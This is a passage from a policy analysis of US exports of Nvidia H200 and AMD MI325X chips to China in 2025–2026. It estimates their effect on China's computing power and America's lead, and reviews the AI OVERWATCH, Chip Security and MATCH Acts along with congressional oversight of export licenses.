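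Members of both parties in Congress opposed the sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, publicly told Sacks that he advised Trump not to sell. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

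### How much computing power the sales would have added

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in December 2025 that the effect of the sales would depend mostly on whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

CNAS estimated that the January rule would allow exports of up to 850,000 H200s, half the number sold for use in the United States. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025 and that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, were for American use. Including AMD's MI325X raised the limit to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

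For comparison, CNAS estimated China's own output in 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. The figure averages two very different forecasts, one from SemiAnalysis and one from Bloomberg, which expected Huawei to make 700,000 chips. CNAS warned that the real number could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage.

China's existing stock of AI chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI counted allegations of diverted or missing chips equal to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which it said was a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal and domestic sources, or 1.5 million including the chips allegedly diverted or missing. The table treats the H100 and H200 as equal because they have the same total processing performance (TPP), and it counts each MI325X as 1.3 H200s.

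| Chips sold to China | H200 equivalents | Compared with China's 2026 output | Compared with China's stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3,000,000 | 7.7 times | 200% |
| CNAS's estimate of the cap | 890,000 | 2.3 times | 59% |
| H200s and MI325Xs licensed by May 2026 | About 975,000 | 2.5 times | 65% |
| H200s licensed by May 2026 | About 580,000 | 1.5 times | 39% |
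| H200s Nvidia sold by October 2026 | At most 110,000 | 0.3 times | 7% |

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, found that exports at the full cap would raise China's "total processing power" by over 250%. That is right only if China starts with the equivalent of about 356,000 H200s, which is close to one year of Chinese production. Compared with all the processing power China already had, the increase is nearer 60%.

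The licensed total in the table is higher than CNAS's estimate of the cap because of AMD. Nvidia's 580,000 chips were well under a cap of 850,000. But by CNAS's figures, AMD had sold so few MI325Xs that it could have exported only about 31,000 to China, and BIS licensed 300,000. Either AMD had sold far more of the chips in the United States than CNAS thought, or BIS licensed more than its own rule allowed AMD to ship.

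### The effect on America's lead

The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips made in 2026. The higher figure applies if American companies make full use of Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper and Huawei chips lack.

The institute expected unlimited H200 exports to shrink the lead to between 6.7 times and little more than parity. Its scenarios assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies. In the worst cases for the United States, factories would also make H200s for China instead of Blackwell chips for American customers.

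BIS did not allow unlimited exports, so these results overstate what the arrangement could have done. A rough estimate for other quantities combines the institute's lead with CNAS's figure for Chinese output:

new lead = old lead ÷ (1 + H200s sold ÷ 390,000)

If China had received all 580,000 licensed H200s, the lead would have fallen from 21–49 times to about 8–20 times. The 110,000 that Nvidia may have sold would reduce it to about 16–38 times. These estimates exclude AMD's chips, smuggling, rentals and any loss of American production.

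The Institute for Progress gave a lower estimate of Chinese chip production in March 2026, when it wrote that a million exported chips would be about four times China's output for the year. At that level of output, the 580,000 licensed chips would have cut the lead to about 6–15 times.

The licensed chips would have cut America's lead in new computing power by more than half, but the United States would still have been far ahead. The actual sales had a much smaller effect. CNAS also noted that the lead would grow again if American computing power kept tripling each year while exports stayed fixed.

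How the chips are distributed matters too, because training a large model takes many chips working together. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centers, had in March 2026. BIS seems to have limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each chipmaker, so no single company could have bought that many H200s. But 75,000 is still a lot for inference, since IAPS estimated that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000.

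The opponents made a large error in forecasting Chinese demand for the H200. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected strong demand, partly because Beijing had not restricted the chip, but Beijing did so within weeks. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the CFR collection, was more cautious and noted early reports that China might reject the chips.

### The military argument

Mast and Representative Gregory Meeks also opposed the sales because the Chinese military could use the chips. In a letter to BIS, Meeks and Warren quoted the Justice Department's description of H200s as "integral to modern military applications," according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

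It is hard to sell chips to civilian companies in China without helping the military, because the military buys AI from those companies. CNAS cited research finding that nearly three-quarters of the companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS wrote that scholars had documented dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

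Front companies are another risk. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million processors from TSMC despite American sanctions.

There is no public evidence that a licensed H200 reached the Chinese military in 2026. This is only weak evidence that none did, because few of the chips had arrived and American inspectors had little way to check what happened to them.

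China's military doesn't need the H200 to use Chinese AI. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's parameters, a military laboratory can run it on Huawei chips. The H200 would help the military mainly by letting civilian labs train better models for it to copy or buy. The military argument against the sales is therefore largely about China's total computing power. Keeping H200s away from military buyers would not fully address that concern, even if BIS could enforce such a condition.

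### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports like the one it has over arms sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. It sets two thresholds of chip performance:

- Above the lower threshold, an exporter needs a license, and Congress can block it by passing a joint resolution.
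- Above the higher threshold, exports to China and other countries of concern are banned. Meeks said this would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years.

The H200 falls between the two. Meeks said he would have preferred a ban on H200 sales, but that the bill would delay them and let Congress review them. He had introduced his own bill in December 2025 to ban exports of the H200 and better chips, but the committee had not yet taken it up.

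Congress's power to block a license is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. Trump had personally approved the H200 sales, so he would very likely have vetoed a resolution against them.

Sacks opposed the bill. He shared a post claiming that it "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and added, "Correct." The post also said that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were behind the bill. Mast replied that the bill supported Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips.

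Representatives Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, both Republicans, voted against the bill and did not explain their votes at the meeting. Darrell Issa, another Republican, voted present. He said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested that it review applications at the start of the process to avoid holding up production.

Republicans on the committee were willing to create a review but not to criticize the deal Trump had just made. When Gabe Amo, a Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, the committee rejected it along party lines. The 42–2 vote therefore does not show that the committee opposed the sales.

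Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got a different version into the Senate's defense bill in July. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that version would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months and require an individual license for other chips. Before approving licenses for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports won't reduce American supply, take factory capacity, violate the rules on users or give unauthorized parties remote access.

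Banks presented this as putting the January H200 rule into law. Under that rule, the government relies on certifications that Nvidia makes to BIS. Banks's version would require the government to vouch for the exports itself, which would make it easier for Congress to hold officials responsible if they were wrong. It would still allow sales of chips like the H200 to China. The key provisions he listed did not include the 50% cap or the US laboratory test.

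### The Chip Security Act

Smuggled chips never go through a license review, so the AI OVERWATCH Act does little about them. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling easier to detect. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

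According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, the committee's version gave the department a year to do this and several mechanisms to choose from. The mechanisms include periodic inspections of the data center and checking a chip's location over a network.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore and the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, the round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds. If someone has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, it takes at least 26 milliseconds. A distant chip cannot reply faster than the signal travels, though a slow network can make a nearby chip look distant.

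The method could detect a chip that is moved from Malaysia to China. It would do little about licensed H200s, which are supposed to be in China, because it cannot distinguish a cloud company's data center from a military laboratory in the same city. It also cannot identify who uses a chip remotely.

Rehman objected that periodic inspections give operators time to hide things, and said inspectors should come at random. She also thought the deadlines were too long and assumed chip industry lobbying had lengthened them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be wary of location checks, because Beijing had cast doubt on the H20 by pointing to an earlier American proposal for such checks.

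By December, Nvidia was more willing to track its chips. It announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### The defense bill in December 2026

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July they moved to include three measures on chip exports, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

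The last important holdout was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On December 3 he signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the measures and that Congress might release the final text within days. The negotiated package includes:

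- **The AI OVERWATCH Act.** It bans sales of chips like Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centers.
- **The Chip Security Act.** It requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- **The MATCH Act.** It restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies could still do it with American permission.

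If the United States withholds its chips, China has more reason to make its own, and it needs foreign machines to do that. The MATCH Act is meant to address this weakness in the case against selling by limiting China's access to those machines.

The package still had opponents. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defense bill without the chip measures, which he said would harm the American AI chip industry, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). (NDAA stands for National Defense Authorization Act, the bill's formal name.)

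Huang was less openly hostile than Nvidia had been a year earlier, when it helped get the GAIN AI Act removed from the defense bill. His December statement included the principle that America should get the most advanced chips first, which was also the act's aim. Banks reminded him at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the act.

The three measures were not yet law in early December, because both chambers still had to pass the final bill and Trump had to sign it. The agreement was a good sign for supporters but did not guarantee passage, since the GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate before negotiators dropped it.

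### The power to demand license records

The Export Control Reform Act already lets the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee request information that the Commerce Department obtains while administering export controls, and the department must provide it. This includes license applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision, according to the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks.

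Meeks and Warren used this power on December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. They asked for the records by January 12 and for a briefing before BIS approved any license. Both are Democrats, and they did not need Republican support to make the request.

Publishing the records is harder because the committee, which the majority party controls, has to invoke the national interest exception. Mast did not use the exception until November 2026, six months after the last approvals in the records, and BIS can license hundreds of thousands of chips in six months.

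On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear at a hearing on December 17, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Lutnick wrote the same day that he would attend.

### Which measures would have stopped the sales

Only Meeks's bill would have blocked the H200 sales outright. The others would have delayed them or made them easier to follow.

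| Measure | Would it have blocked the H200 sales? | Would it bind the next president? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeks's bill | Yes | Yes, unless Congress changed the law or the ban expired |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House committee version | Only if Congress overrode a veto | The review would; a two-year Blackwell ban probably would not |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, defense bill version | Only if Congress overrode a veto | Any permanent review would; an 18-month Blackwell ban would not |
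| Chip Security Act | No | Yes, but the Commerce Department chooses the mechanism |
| Power to demand records | No | Yes, it is already law |

If Trump signed the defense bill at the end of December 2026, an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would end in the middle of 2028, and a two-year ban at the end of that year. Either ban would expire before the next president takes office in January 2029, so unless Congress extended it, it would restrict only Trump, who had already said he did not want to sell Blackwell chips to China.

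The review of licenses could stay in force longer and would matter more for chips like the H200. CNAS pointed out that the January rule is only a statement of current policy, which the administration can change at any time. BIS could raise the 50% cap or allow better chips without asking Congress. If the law required a license, a certification and a 30-day wait for each sale, a later president could not drop those steps without Congress, though he could still approve the sale once they were complete.

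A 30-day wait would have made little difference to deliveries in 2026, because Beijing kept out most of the licensed chips. But it would have given Congress the details of each sale before the chips shipped, instead of months later.
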